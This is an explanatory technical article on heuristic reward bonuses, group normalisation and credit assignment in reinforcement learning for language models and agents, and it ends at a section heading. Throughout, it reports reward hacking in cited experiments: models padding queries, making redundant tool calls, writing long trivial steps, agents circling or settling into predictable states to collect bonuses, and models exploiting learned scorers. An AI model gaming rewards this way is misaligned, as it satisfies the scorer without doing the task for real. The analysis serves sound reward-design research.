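# Heuristic reward bonuses for dense credit assignment in language-model reinforcement learning, and how they change the objective

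## Credit assignment when only the final answer is scored

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a generate-evaluate-update loop and contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, which uses a fixed set of demonstrations. In mathematics and programming, the grade usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. This grade is a single number, the outcome reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

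A response can be very long, and R does not show which parts helped. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for grade-school arithmetic and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search engine or a command line, often take 10 to 100 turns, and a whole attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens but receive only one grade. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to reward or credit intermediate steps, and some of these methods change what the model optimises.

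### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is standardly modeled as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves through states by taking actions and collects rewards along the way. In text generation, the state s_t is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action a_t is the next token, which is appended to the text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that this transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of token. The language model is the policy π, which assigns a probability π(a_t | s_t) to each possible next token. Every reward is zero until the last token, which receives R. Because responses have finite length, practitioners commonly skip discounting, which gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

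For agents, it is often more convenient to treat a whole turn as one action, such as some reasoning followed by a tool call. The tool's reply then becomes part of the next state. The environment also adds randomness, because a web page or a search index can return different things on different days. *AdaStep* (2026), a training method for such agents, uses this form. A single action may span thousands of tokens, and the reward is zero until the final step, where it is 1 for success. Because the model did not write the tool's reply, *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for search agents, masks the retrieved text and adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own reasoning, queries and answers. The mathematics is the same whether a "step" is a token, a line of reasoning or a turn.

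### The objective and the update

Training aims at the highest expected outcome reward,

J(π) = E[R],

where the average runs over tasks and over the responses that π writes to them. With R equal to 0 or 1, J is simply the success rate. Each update moves the weights along an estimate of the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest:

∇J(π) = E[ Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ].

The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen step more probable. Its multiplier, A(s_t, a_t), sets the size of the change, and a negative value reverses the direction. Credit assignment means choosing this multiplier for each step. The sum runs over the steps of one response, and E averages over many responses.

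*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several numbers that can be used there and give the same gradient on average. The crudest is the total reward of the response. The return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from step t to the end, is less noisy because a step cannot affect rewards that came before it. When R is the only reward, the return-to-go equals R at every step, so using it reduces noise only if rewards are added at earlier steps. Subtracting a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action taken there, can make the updates much less noisy while leaving their average unchanged.

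The usual baseline is the value V(s_t), the expected outcome reward if the current policy continues from s_t. The advantage A(s_t, a_t) is the expected outcome reward after taking a_t, minus V(s_t). It measures how much better a step is than the policy's average step from the same point. Schulman and colleagues note that the advantage gives almost the lowest possible noise of all the choices. The true advantage is unknown, so every algorithm has to estimate it.

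### A toy task

A small invented task puts numbers on these quantities. An agent receives a question and can take one of three courses.

| Course | Probability under the starting policy | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1/3 | 60% |
| Search once, then answer | 1/3 | 80% |
| Search three times, then answer | 1/3 | 70% |

The agent always follows a second search with a third, so it never answers after exactly two. It does worse with three searches than with one because irrelevant text piles up in the state. The percentages are made up, but real models show a similar pattern. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improves accuracy on answerable questions, but that models often search when it does not help and take in irrelevant context as a result.

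The starting policy succeeds 70% of the time. Always searching once would raise J to 0.8, and no policy does better. Only two real decisions lie on the way there. At the start the agent answers with probability 1/3 and searches with probability 2/3; after one search it answers or searches again with probability 1/2 each. So the value is 0.70 at the start, 0.75 after one search (halfway between 80% and 70%) and 0.70 again after the second. The advantages follow by subtraction:

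- answering at once: 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10
- the first search: 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05
- answering after one search: 0.80 − 0.75 = +0.05
- the second search: 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05
- the third search, which is automatic: 0

An update based on these numbers would make the first search more likely and the second less likely. But the agent's designer has only a set of attempts, each marked right or wrong.

### How PPO and GRPO estimate the advantage

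*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict the value of each state. For every token in a sampled response, PPO computes an advantage by comparing the critic's prediction with what came afterwards, which can be the final outcome, the critic's own prediction one token later, or a blend. A parameter λ sets the blend. At λ = 1 only the observed outcome counts, while lower values rely more on the critic's later predictions, which reduces noise but lets the critic's errors affect the update. The critic learns by minimising its squared error against a target computed from the sampled rewards. PPO uses each batch of responses for several updates and limits how far the policy moves by tracking the ratio between each token's new and old probability.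 Once that ratio has left a set range (0.8 to 1.2, say) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token is rewarded. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This step, called group normalisation, also rescales any bonus mixed into the reward. The result is used as the advantage of every token in the response. If 2 responses out of 8 succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a successful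 response gets +1.73 and each token of a failed one gets −0.58. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the core of the method as REINFORCE, an older algorithm that credits every step with the observed return, with the group mean as a baseline. That mean estimates the value of the prompt, but GRPO also applies it at every later token, where the true value may be very different.

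### Why one score is a weak signal

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to locate the first mistake in failed solutions to mathematics problems, and more than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step. GRPO gives the fifty or more sound steps before such a mistake the same negative number as the mistake itself. In a successful response, it gives filler and false starts the same positive number as the useful steps. The toy task has this problem even though it has only two decisions. One in five search-once attempts fails, and the update then lowers the probability of both steps of the best course of action.

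The update is still correct on average, because over enough attempts a good step appears more often in successes than in failures and the undeserved blame cancels out. But this can take many attempts. In the toy task, with a baseline of 0.7, a single attempt gives every step +0.3 or −0.7, while the true advantages are no larger than 0.1. It takes about 150 attempts at each of the two searching courses before the gap between their success rates, 80% and 70%, is twice its standard error.

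Noise should be worse on longer tasks, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives some theory and a good deal of evidence for this. It proves an upper bound on the noise that grows in proportion to the number of steps when the reward stays between 0 and 1, and it reports more noise at longer horizons in simulated control tasks. It also compares PPO and GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO tended to catch up as the batches grew. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched or overtook PPO at 256 to 1,024 attempts per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On long command-line tasks, GRPO caught up only at 2,048, though each setting had only one training run, so the exact figure deserves little weight. More samples can therefore help make up for coarse credit, but long agent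 attempts take more compute to generate.

When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate and note that it still uses its full generation budget. Earlier measurements attribute roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for a training step to generation. A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no gradient, but the model has less left to learn from that prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that a group of G attempts is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 6% on the toy task and 92% on a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred.

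Hard training sets contain many such problems. On the Olympiad-level problems that *InT* uses, Yang and colleagues found no successes in more than 80% of groups at the start of training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes problems with almost no successful attempts as a "dead zone". On its hard set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of problems within 16 tries. Larger groups catch some of the rare successes, but they don't help when the success rate is exactly zero.

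Developers of long-running agents report both difficulties. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on command-line tasks with up to 300 or more tool calls. One batch of attempts took hundreds of sandbox-hours, and a right-or-wrong outcome returned one bit per attempt. Their first campaign with that reward never beat the supervised model it was meant to improve. They then switched to a graded score, the number of tests passed, and tried GRPO. Its held-out success rate was 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates, which they attribute partly to uniform groups and partly to the single advantage that all tokens share. Two checkpoints of one run are weak evidence against GRPO. The PPO system they settled on reached 64.0%, but the binary and graded campaigns also differed in training tasks and starting model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the graded reward alone. *KAT-Coder-V2.5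 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent, also gives coarse credit and noisy gradients as reasons for preferring PPO.

Designers respond in two ways. One is to attach a bonus (an extra reward or penalty) to intermediate events, such as a valid tool call, a useful search or a step that some judge marks correct. The return-to-go then differs from step to step, which makes the signal dense, and it can do so even when every attempt fails. However, the model now maximises R plus the bonuses rather than R alone. The other is to keep R as the only reward, estimate the value at points along the way, either with a critic or by running fresh attempts from there, and credit each step with the change in value it brings. *OPPO* (2026) frames this as dividing a fixed budget, R − V(s_0), among the steps of a response. On a problem that the model never solves, the budget and the value at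 every point the model reaches are zero, so no step receives any credit.

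## Hand-designed bonuses and the objective they create

Once a designer pays bonuses for intermediate events, training aims at

J′(π) = E[R] + β · E[sum of bonuses],

where β is the weight on the bonuses and a penalty counts as a negative bonus. J′ ranks policies by a mixture of accuracy and bonuses, so its best policy can differ from the best policy for R. Let B(π) stand for the second average, the bonuses that π collects per response. A policy π₂ that is less accurate than π₁ still comes out ahead under J′ whenever

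β · (B(π₂) − B(π₁)) > J(π₁) − J(π₂).

The weight β therefore sets how much the bonus counts relative to accuracy. At β = 0.1, one extra bonus of size 1 per response raises the objective as much as a ten-percentage-point gain in accuracy, whatever the designer meant the bonus to encourage.

By the same inequality, a bonus is harmless if all the policies being compared collect the same amount of it, because the left side is then zero and accuracy alone determines which is best. If bonuses are never negative and their sum is capped at M per response, the best policy under J′ is at most βM less accurate than the best policy for R, and the actual loss within that limit depends on the task.

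### The toy task with a bonus for searching

Suppose the designer of the toy task notices that the starting policy often answers without searching, and adds a bonus of β for each search. Answering at once is then worth 0.6, one search 0.8 + β and three searches 0.7 + 3β. When β exceeds 0.05, three searches are worth more than one, so the best policy for J′ always searches three times, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

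| Course | R only | 0.03 per search | 0.10 per search | 0.05 for the first search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Search once | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Search three times | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The best policy changes abruptly at the threshold, but even a smaller bonus makes the model much slower to learn to stop searching, and only slightly faster to learn to start. At 0.03 per search, the advantage of searching once rather than three times shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, while the noise from right and wrong answers stays the same. That advantage then reaches twice its standard error only after about 925 attempts with each number of searches, up from about 150.

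A one-off bonus b for the first search removes the incentive to repeat the search. One search is worth 0.8 + b and three are worth 0.7 + b, so one search is better by 0.10 however large b is. But the bonus can still do harm on other questions. Suppose the model gets an easy question right 90% of the time without searching and 88% of the time with a search, because the results distract it. Searching is then worth 0.88 + b, which exceeds 0.90 once b is above 0.02. The bonus of 0.05 in the last column is therefore harmless on the original question but causes a needless search on every easy one. The designer could withhold the bonus on easy questions, but would have to know which questions are easy, and that changes as the model improves.

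### Ranking the outcome above the process

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, ran into this conflict in mathematical reasoning. In their system, a large language model reads each response alongside the reference answer and lists the steps that contain errors. Each token then receives

r_t = W_whole · R − W_process · e_t,

where e_t is 1 if the token belongs to a faulty step and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues write that the penalty turns the optimisation "from a single-objective setting into a multi-objective one". To keep the objectives in order, they require W_whole to exceed W_process. With weights of 2 and 1, a token in a correct response earns +2, or +1 inside a faulty step. A token in a failed response earns 0 or −1. Every correct response therefore outranks every failed one. With a process weight of 5, a faulty step on the way to a right answer would earn −3, less than a sound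 step in a failed response.

The rule ranks individual responses, but training compares policies by their average reward over many responses. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and makes some slip in every response, while another is right 50% of the time and never slips. If whole responses score on the same four levels, the first policy averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and the second averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0. The less accurate policy scores higher even though the weights satisfy the rule. At these weights, removing the slips from a tenth of all responses raises the average reward as much as improving accuracy by five percentage points.

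Xie and colleagues tested four process weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, holding the outcome weight at 2. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 29.3% at a process weight of 0.1, 30.2% at 1, 29.5% at 2 and 26.2% at 5, compared with 28.8% for ordinary GRPO. The first three figures are within a point of each other, and the weight of 2, which breaks the rule, gave the best score on one of the benchmarks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a very heavy process weight than for the exact rule. At a weight of 5, responses grew longer and the reward per token rose while accuracy fell, because the model was writing long strings of simple, correct steps. Models exploit process reward models, which are trained to score each step, in similar ways.

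### What designers pay for

Yang and colleagues note in their survey of reinforcement learning for language models that most current systems add several bonuses to the outcome reward with fixed weights, and they warn that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit. The bonuses differ considerably in how easily a model can collect them without getting more answers right.

The simplest ones pay for format. The company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on

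reward = accuracy + format,

with equal weights. The format part pays for placing the reasoning between designated markers, which keeps it separate from the answer. Equal weights sound dangerous, but the two parts hardly compete. A model can add the markers to any response, right or wrong, and once it always does so, the bonus no longer distinguishes one policy from another. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, gives typical values of 1 for the right format and 0 or −1 for the wrong one. It adds that some projects may not need a format bonus at all.

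How strictly the reward enforces formatting matters early in training, when formatting errors are common. *Search-P1* (2026) compared two formatting rules for a search agent. The strict rule gave badly formatted responses no reward, which left early rewards close to zero. The softer rule still gave these responses some feedback, and training converged much faster.

Bonuses for tool use are riskier, because a model can nearly always make another call. The chemistry experiments in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) include a real counterpart to the toy task. One run rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for making the calls in a reference solution and did not penalize extra ones. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question, against 3.15 in the reference solutions. Half of its calls were repeats, and 97% of attempts reached the call limit without giving an answer. The problem went away when the reward also counted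 precision, the share of calls that belonged to the reference solution. The number of calls came within 0.1 of the reference, and every attempt ended properly.

*LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for long searches, rewards tool calls more cautiously. Its accuracy reward is 0.9y, where y is a judge's score for the answer, which leaves room for a search bonus. The bonus grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30. It is also multiplied by the accuracy reward, so a failed attempt gets no bonus.

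This gate is only a limited fix. Applied to the bonus per search in the toy task, it would make one search worth 0.8 × (1 + β) and three searches worth 0.7 × (1 + 3β). Three searches would then earn more reward when β is above about 0.077 instead of 0.05, because a long route to a right answer still earns more than a short one. The gate also removes one of the main benefits of a bonus, since every bonus is zero when every attempt fails, and the group again has no signal.

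Some designers pay for the evidence that a search brings back instead of for the search itself. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, measure it with the policy's own probabilities. For search t, the information gain is

IG_t = log π(correct answer | retrieved documents) − average of log π(correct answer | random documents).

The method then adds 0.3 · IG_t, divided by the number of query tokens, to the advantage of each token in the search query. In one example, the question is who the father of the founder of experimental psychology was. The retrieved page raises the log-probability of the correct name from −3.54 to −1.82, a gain of 1.72.

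Several corrections keep this bonus from encouraging unwanted behavior. Liang and colleagues multiply negative gains by 0.1. With full-strength penalties, the model learned to search less and less, because a policy that never searches gets a total bonus of zero, which is higher than a negative total. Average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 43.0% to 39.1%, below the 40.3% of the same system with no such bonus. Without the division by query length, the model padded its queries to get a larger bonus, and accuracy was 40.8%.

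They also set gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, which partly solves the easy-question problem. A model that already knows when the Eiffel Tower was completed gains nothing from a search, and a page full of other dates can lower its confidence. After training, the model made 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on questions that need several, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for the system trained without the bonus. So a bonus tied closely to usefulness can reduce needless searching. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) pursues the same aim with a language model that labels every tool call. Redundant calls lower the reward even when the answer is right, and failed attempts earn capped credit for searches that explore something new.

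For jobs that divide into parts, a designer can pay for subgoals reached. *ASTRA* (2026) computes recall r, the share of required sub-tasks that the agent solves, and precision p, the number solved per tool call. The reward is

2pr / (p + r).

The formula fixes the trade-off between solving more sub-tasks and making fewer calls, with no separate coefficient. On a job with four sub-tasks, solving all four in eight calls earns 0.67, and so does solving only two in two calls. Whether these deserve the same score depends on how much an extra call matters and how valuable a half-finished job is. In a test run that rewarded only precision, the number of turns dropped sharply.

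CAPO's penalty belongs to the family that pays for steps judged correct. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a looser version for mathematics:

reward = correct + format + β · reasoning.

A language model compares the responses to one prompt and gives each a reasoning score between 0 and 1. The score covers the whole response, so it distinguishes between failed attempts but does not show where the mistake is. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers of this general kind for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

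Many of these bonuses grow with the length of an attempt, so designers often add a penalty for length. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains tool-using agents partly on coverage, the share of reference steps that their calls match. Extra calls raise the chance of a match, so the system subtracts

α · max(0, calls − budget) / budget,

where α sets the strength and the budget grows with the complexity of the task. An agent that makes six calls on a budget of four loses 0.5α. Removing the penalty cost about nine points across three benchmarks. Removing a bonus for using the tools named in the reference solution cost about as much.

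Other penalties are based on token count. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe DAPO, a training method whose penalty starts at a set length and grows as the response gets longer. They also describe LEASH, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, raising it when responses exceed a target length and lowering it when they fall below. With LEASH, the designer chooses a target length instead of a penalty weight, and a sensible length is often easier to choose.

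Language consistency is a different case, because designers usually want it for its own sake. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added

language reward = words in the target language / all words

directly to the total. If a correct answer earns 1, going from 90% to 100% of words in one language is worth as much as ten points of accuracy. The reported cost was much smaller than that. Performance stayed about the same on mathematics and dropped slightly on coding, and DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the text more readable. A high exchange rate does little damage when a model can satisfy both aims at once. The small loss that remained was a price DeepSeek chose to pay, since R did not measure readability.

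In translation, the language bonus can also help the main task. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, with a reward for closeness in meaning. Without a language-consistency reward, the model often mixed the two languages. Adding that reward gave the best similarity score of the combinations compared.

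### When a bonus makes a task learnable

The case for bonuses is clearest where agents learn almost nothing from the outcome reward alone. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Language models wrote the reward functions, short programs that add bonuses along the way. The agents trained on these rewards were small PPO policies, not language models, and the paper does not extend its claims to language-model agents.

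Claude Haiku 4.5 first wrote a single draft of each reward function. For the refined version, an agent trained on the draft for 500 episodes, and Claude then received its own code, the agent's results and warnings about likely faults. It could revise the function up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for four of the tasks.

| Task | No bonuses | First draft | After refinement | Human-designed bonuses |
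|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8, an untrained agent rarely completes the whole sequence by chance, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Training 50% longer without bonuses raised success only to 4.7%. The agent is much more likely to pick up the key by chance, and a bonus for doing so gives it a first step to repeat. On LavaGap and FourRooms (lower rows), however, agents did best without bonuses, although human-designed bonuses came within about a point on LavaGap.

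The failures often involved repeated bonuses. One draft for DoorKey-8×8 gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps in any direction earned a full point. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, where small, frequent rewards overwhelm the signal from the task. Yang and colleagues recall a well-known earlier case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race.

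One-time bonuses avoid this problem because the reward function records which milestones the agent has reached and rewards each only once per episode. Another DoorKey draft did this for the key (0.2) and the door (0.25), but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. In its trial run, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The next version dropped the per-step bonus and added one for reaching new ground, and success rose to 67%. The final version, after two more revisions, reached 99%. Each revision changed several things, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of the per-step bonus.

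Even one-time bonuses can change which policy is best, as they do on the easy question in the toy task. Wang and colleagues point out that their rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, unlike potential-based rewards, which are computed from changes in a number assigned to each state.

Stricter controls by Wang and colleagues weaken the case for refinement. In their main comparison, the refined version had received both feedback and better general advice, so they gave the first draft the same advice and a full description of the environment, then repeated the test with three language models on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. Refinement changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bonuses still helped on DoorKey-8×8, where first drafts written with the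 better prompt averaged between 79.2% and 99.5% success, compared with 2.3% for agents without bonuses.

Gains for language models have been smaller. Kwok and colleagues added their reasoning score to GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, partly to get a signal from groups in which every attempt fails. The model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer updates. On a robot task, they added a multiple of the estimated progress at every step. Training needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach the same success rate, and final success rose from 69% to 76%. This bonus was repeated, like the one that did so much damage in DoorKey-8×8. Whether a repeated bonus ruins a reward depends on whether an agent can collect it without getting closer to the goal.

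For web search, *DeepDive* (2025) reports that accuracy on a sample of hard questions stayed near 8% without a format reward, but rose steadily and remained about two points higher with one. A penalty for redundant searches also improved accuracy late in training and cut tool calls by roughly 14%. CAPO raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.2% under ordinary GRPO to 34.8%. These improvements are useful, but the models could already solve some of the problems, so there were fewer that a bonus could make solvable.

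*MUA-RL* (2025), by contrast, trains agents that use tools while talking to a user, and gives no bonus for format or successful tool calls. The reward is 1 when the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that complicated rewards can discourage trial and error, and that rewarding only the finished task prevents an agent from getting reward for correct tool syntax alone. The objective stays E[R], but training works only if the starting model completes some of the tasks.

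## How the training algorithm weighs a bonus against the outcome

In the objective J′, β is the fixed weight on bonuses relative to accuracy. Under GRPO, the weight applied in training differs from prompt to prompt, because group normalisation rescales the rewards after the bonuses are added. When every attempt in a group fails, the size of β has almost no effect on the update.

### From reward to update

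An attempt might search three times, earning β each time, and then give an answer that earns R. The algorithm has to turn these rewards into a multiplier for each of the four turns.

The training algorithm can add up the rewards and assign the total, R + 3β, to the whole attempt, or it can keep each turn's reward separate. Either way, it needs a baseline to compare the rewards with. PPO uses its critic's predictions, while GRPO uses a group of rewards from either whole attempts or single turns.

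If the algorithm credits each turn separately, it must also define how far back a reward counts. With the return-to-go, which sums the rewards from a turn onward, the first search gets credit for R + 3β, the second for R + 2β, the third for R + β and the answer for R. If each turn gets credit only for its own reward, every search gets β and the answer gets R. The searches then get no credit for making a right answer possible, however small β is.

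Standard GRPO adds everything up and pools whole attempts, so the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i + βB_i − mean) / (std + ε).

Here B_i is the number of searches, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's total rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

### Four failed attempts

Suppose four attempts at one prompt all fail and make 0, 1, 1 and 3 searches. Their rewards are 0, β, β and 3β, with a mean of 1.25β and a standard deviation of 1.09β. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so the advantages are −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61 whether β is 1 or 0.001.

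Only ε limits this. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that advantages shrink towards zero once ε dominates the denominator. With ε at a common default of one millionth, β would have to fall to about one millionth to halve the advantages.

Now suppose that one of the two attempts with a single search succeeds.

| Attempt | All fail, any β | One success, β = 0.1 | One success, β = 0.01 |
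|---|---|---|---|
| No search | −1.15 | −0.87 | −0.61 |
| One search (the success, if there is one) | −0.23 | +1.68 | +1.73 |
| One search | −0.23 | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| Three searches | +1.61 | −0.17 | −0.54 |

The success now outweighs the search bonuses, and the failed attempt with three searches gets a negative advantage. An extra search adds 0.23 to the advantage at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 0.01, whereas in the group that failed entirely it adds 0.92 at either value. Cutting β tenfold therefore weakens the bonus only in groups that contain a success, where it weakens it about tenfold. On a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred, 96% of groups of four contain no success.

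The same cancellation happens when every attempt succeeds. On easy questions, where the model has the least need to search, a group of right answers therefore pushes it to search more.

A cap on the bonus limits how much accuracy the best policy under J′ can lose, but it doesn't limit the bonus's effect on the normalised update, which no longer follows the gradient of J′. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model on 30 competition problems without reference answers. A response earned +1 if it agreed with the majority of the model's own answers and −1 if not. Responses in the majority also received an adjustment of at most 0.05 either way, which favoured text whose uncertainty varied overall but changed smoothly. This adjustment was too small to rank a minority answer above a majority one. When all the responses agreed, however, only the adjustment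 distinguished them, and normalisation approximately cancelled its coefficient, so it could produce full-size advantages.

In that case, average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher with the adjustment than without it. Normalisation had given a signal to groups that had none, and that signal was apparently of some use.

Normalisation can also erase a bonus. If a bonus multiplies the reward of every correct attempt by 1.2, the rewards become 0 and 1.2, which give the same advantages as 0 and 1. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this problem in earlier methods for training video models.

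### Small bonuses that ruined training

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, used a length penalty to test the effect on grade-school mathematics:

reward = R − λ · min(length / 512, 1),

with length in characters. In a group that fails entirely, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage. At λ = 0.3, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from about 71.5% to an average of 8.0% over four runs of 40 updates. Responses shrank to a few tokens. A single run at λ = 0.1 ended at 5.5%, and one at 0.5 ended at zero with one-token responses.

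Including the penalty in J′ can't explain this, because training made the model much worse even on the combined reward. At λ = 0.3 the penalty subtracts at most 0.3 from a response's reward, so the starting model's combined reward averaged at least 0.41, while the collapsed model's could average no more than 0.08.

Accuracy reached 75.4% when Yu removed groups from the update if all their attempts had the same outcome. DAPO does this by default, but a common implementation lets the user choose which value to compare across attempts. If the user chooses total reward, failed attempts of different lengths have different totals, so their group stays in the update. In one pair of runs, changing only this setting lowered final accuracy from 76.3% to 16.0%.

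How much damage a bonus does depends on how often groups fail and on what the bonus favours. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 91.3% accuracy on the same problems and had at most one all-fail group in a sampled batch of 32, so the penalty could have little effect. The smaller model also kept its accuracy in single runs where the reward favoured wrong answers that were long or correctly formatted. Yu suggests that these shortcuts are safer because they leave the answer intact, but runs of 40 updates are too short to show whether they stay safe.

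Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar collapse in agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step the agent predicted some features of its next observation and received a bonus of λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), where Φ_t is the accuracy of that prediction, between 0 and 1. The intermediate terms cancel when the bonuses are summed, so at λ = 0.1 they add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, while completing the task earned 10.

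Even so, every ALFWorld run that kept this bonus under ordinary group normalisation collapsed. The agents settled into familiar situations that they could predict perfectly and stayed there until time ran out. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the final success rate was 0% or 1% at λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained without the bonus.

The pool made the problem worse because Wang's software normalised individual steps, up to 200 from four attempts. The largest value that normalisation can produce from n numbers is about √n, so a single unusual step could receive an advantage of up to 14, compared with less than 2 in a pool of four attempts. Wang measured advantages of 7 to 9. The small total for each attempt did not prevent this, because the algorithm never normalised that total.

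Wang also replaced the prediction score with random numbers of similar spread, which the agent could not influence. The success rate was 23.4%, with no lasting collapse. Amplified noise is therefore harmful by itself, but the agents got stuck only when they had a score they could exploit.

### Dropping the division

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe three common methods by how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Dr. GRPO comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which also removes a division by response length. With a bonus, its advantage is

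A_i = R_i + βB_i − mean(R + βB).

In every group, a search now counts β and a success counts 1. At β = 0.01, the advantages of the four failed attempts run from −0.0125 to +0.0175, while the success in the mixed group gets +0.75. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that subtracting the group mean equals, up to a constant factor, subtracting the mean of the other attempts. That mean doesn't depend on the attempt it is compared with, so it is a valid baseline, and the update again follows J′ on average, including any bad incentives J′ contains.

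This change prevented both collapses. Yu's small model ended at 71.8% without any filtering, and a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics reached 67.5% instead of zero, with one run each. Wang's agent reached 51.6%, compared with 52.6% for an agent trained the same way without the prediction bonus, so the bonus no longer did harm but still didn't help. Discarding all-fail groups but keeping the division gave 39.6%, perhaps because it removed so many samples and left the amplified bonus in some mixed groups.

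The division also distorts graded scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 gets the same advantages as one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The paper's models improved faster when a fixed scaling factor replaced the division.

But without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, a small reward can be too weak for the model to learn from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with an average of 0% over five runs without the division. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the division had been enlarging the updates from groups whose outputs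 differed only in format.

### Normalising each reward separately

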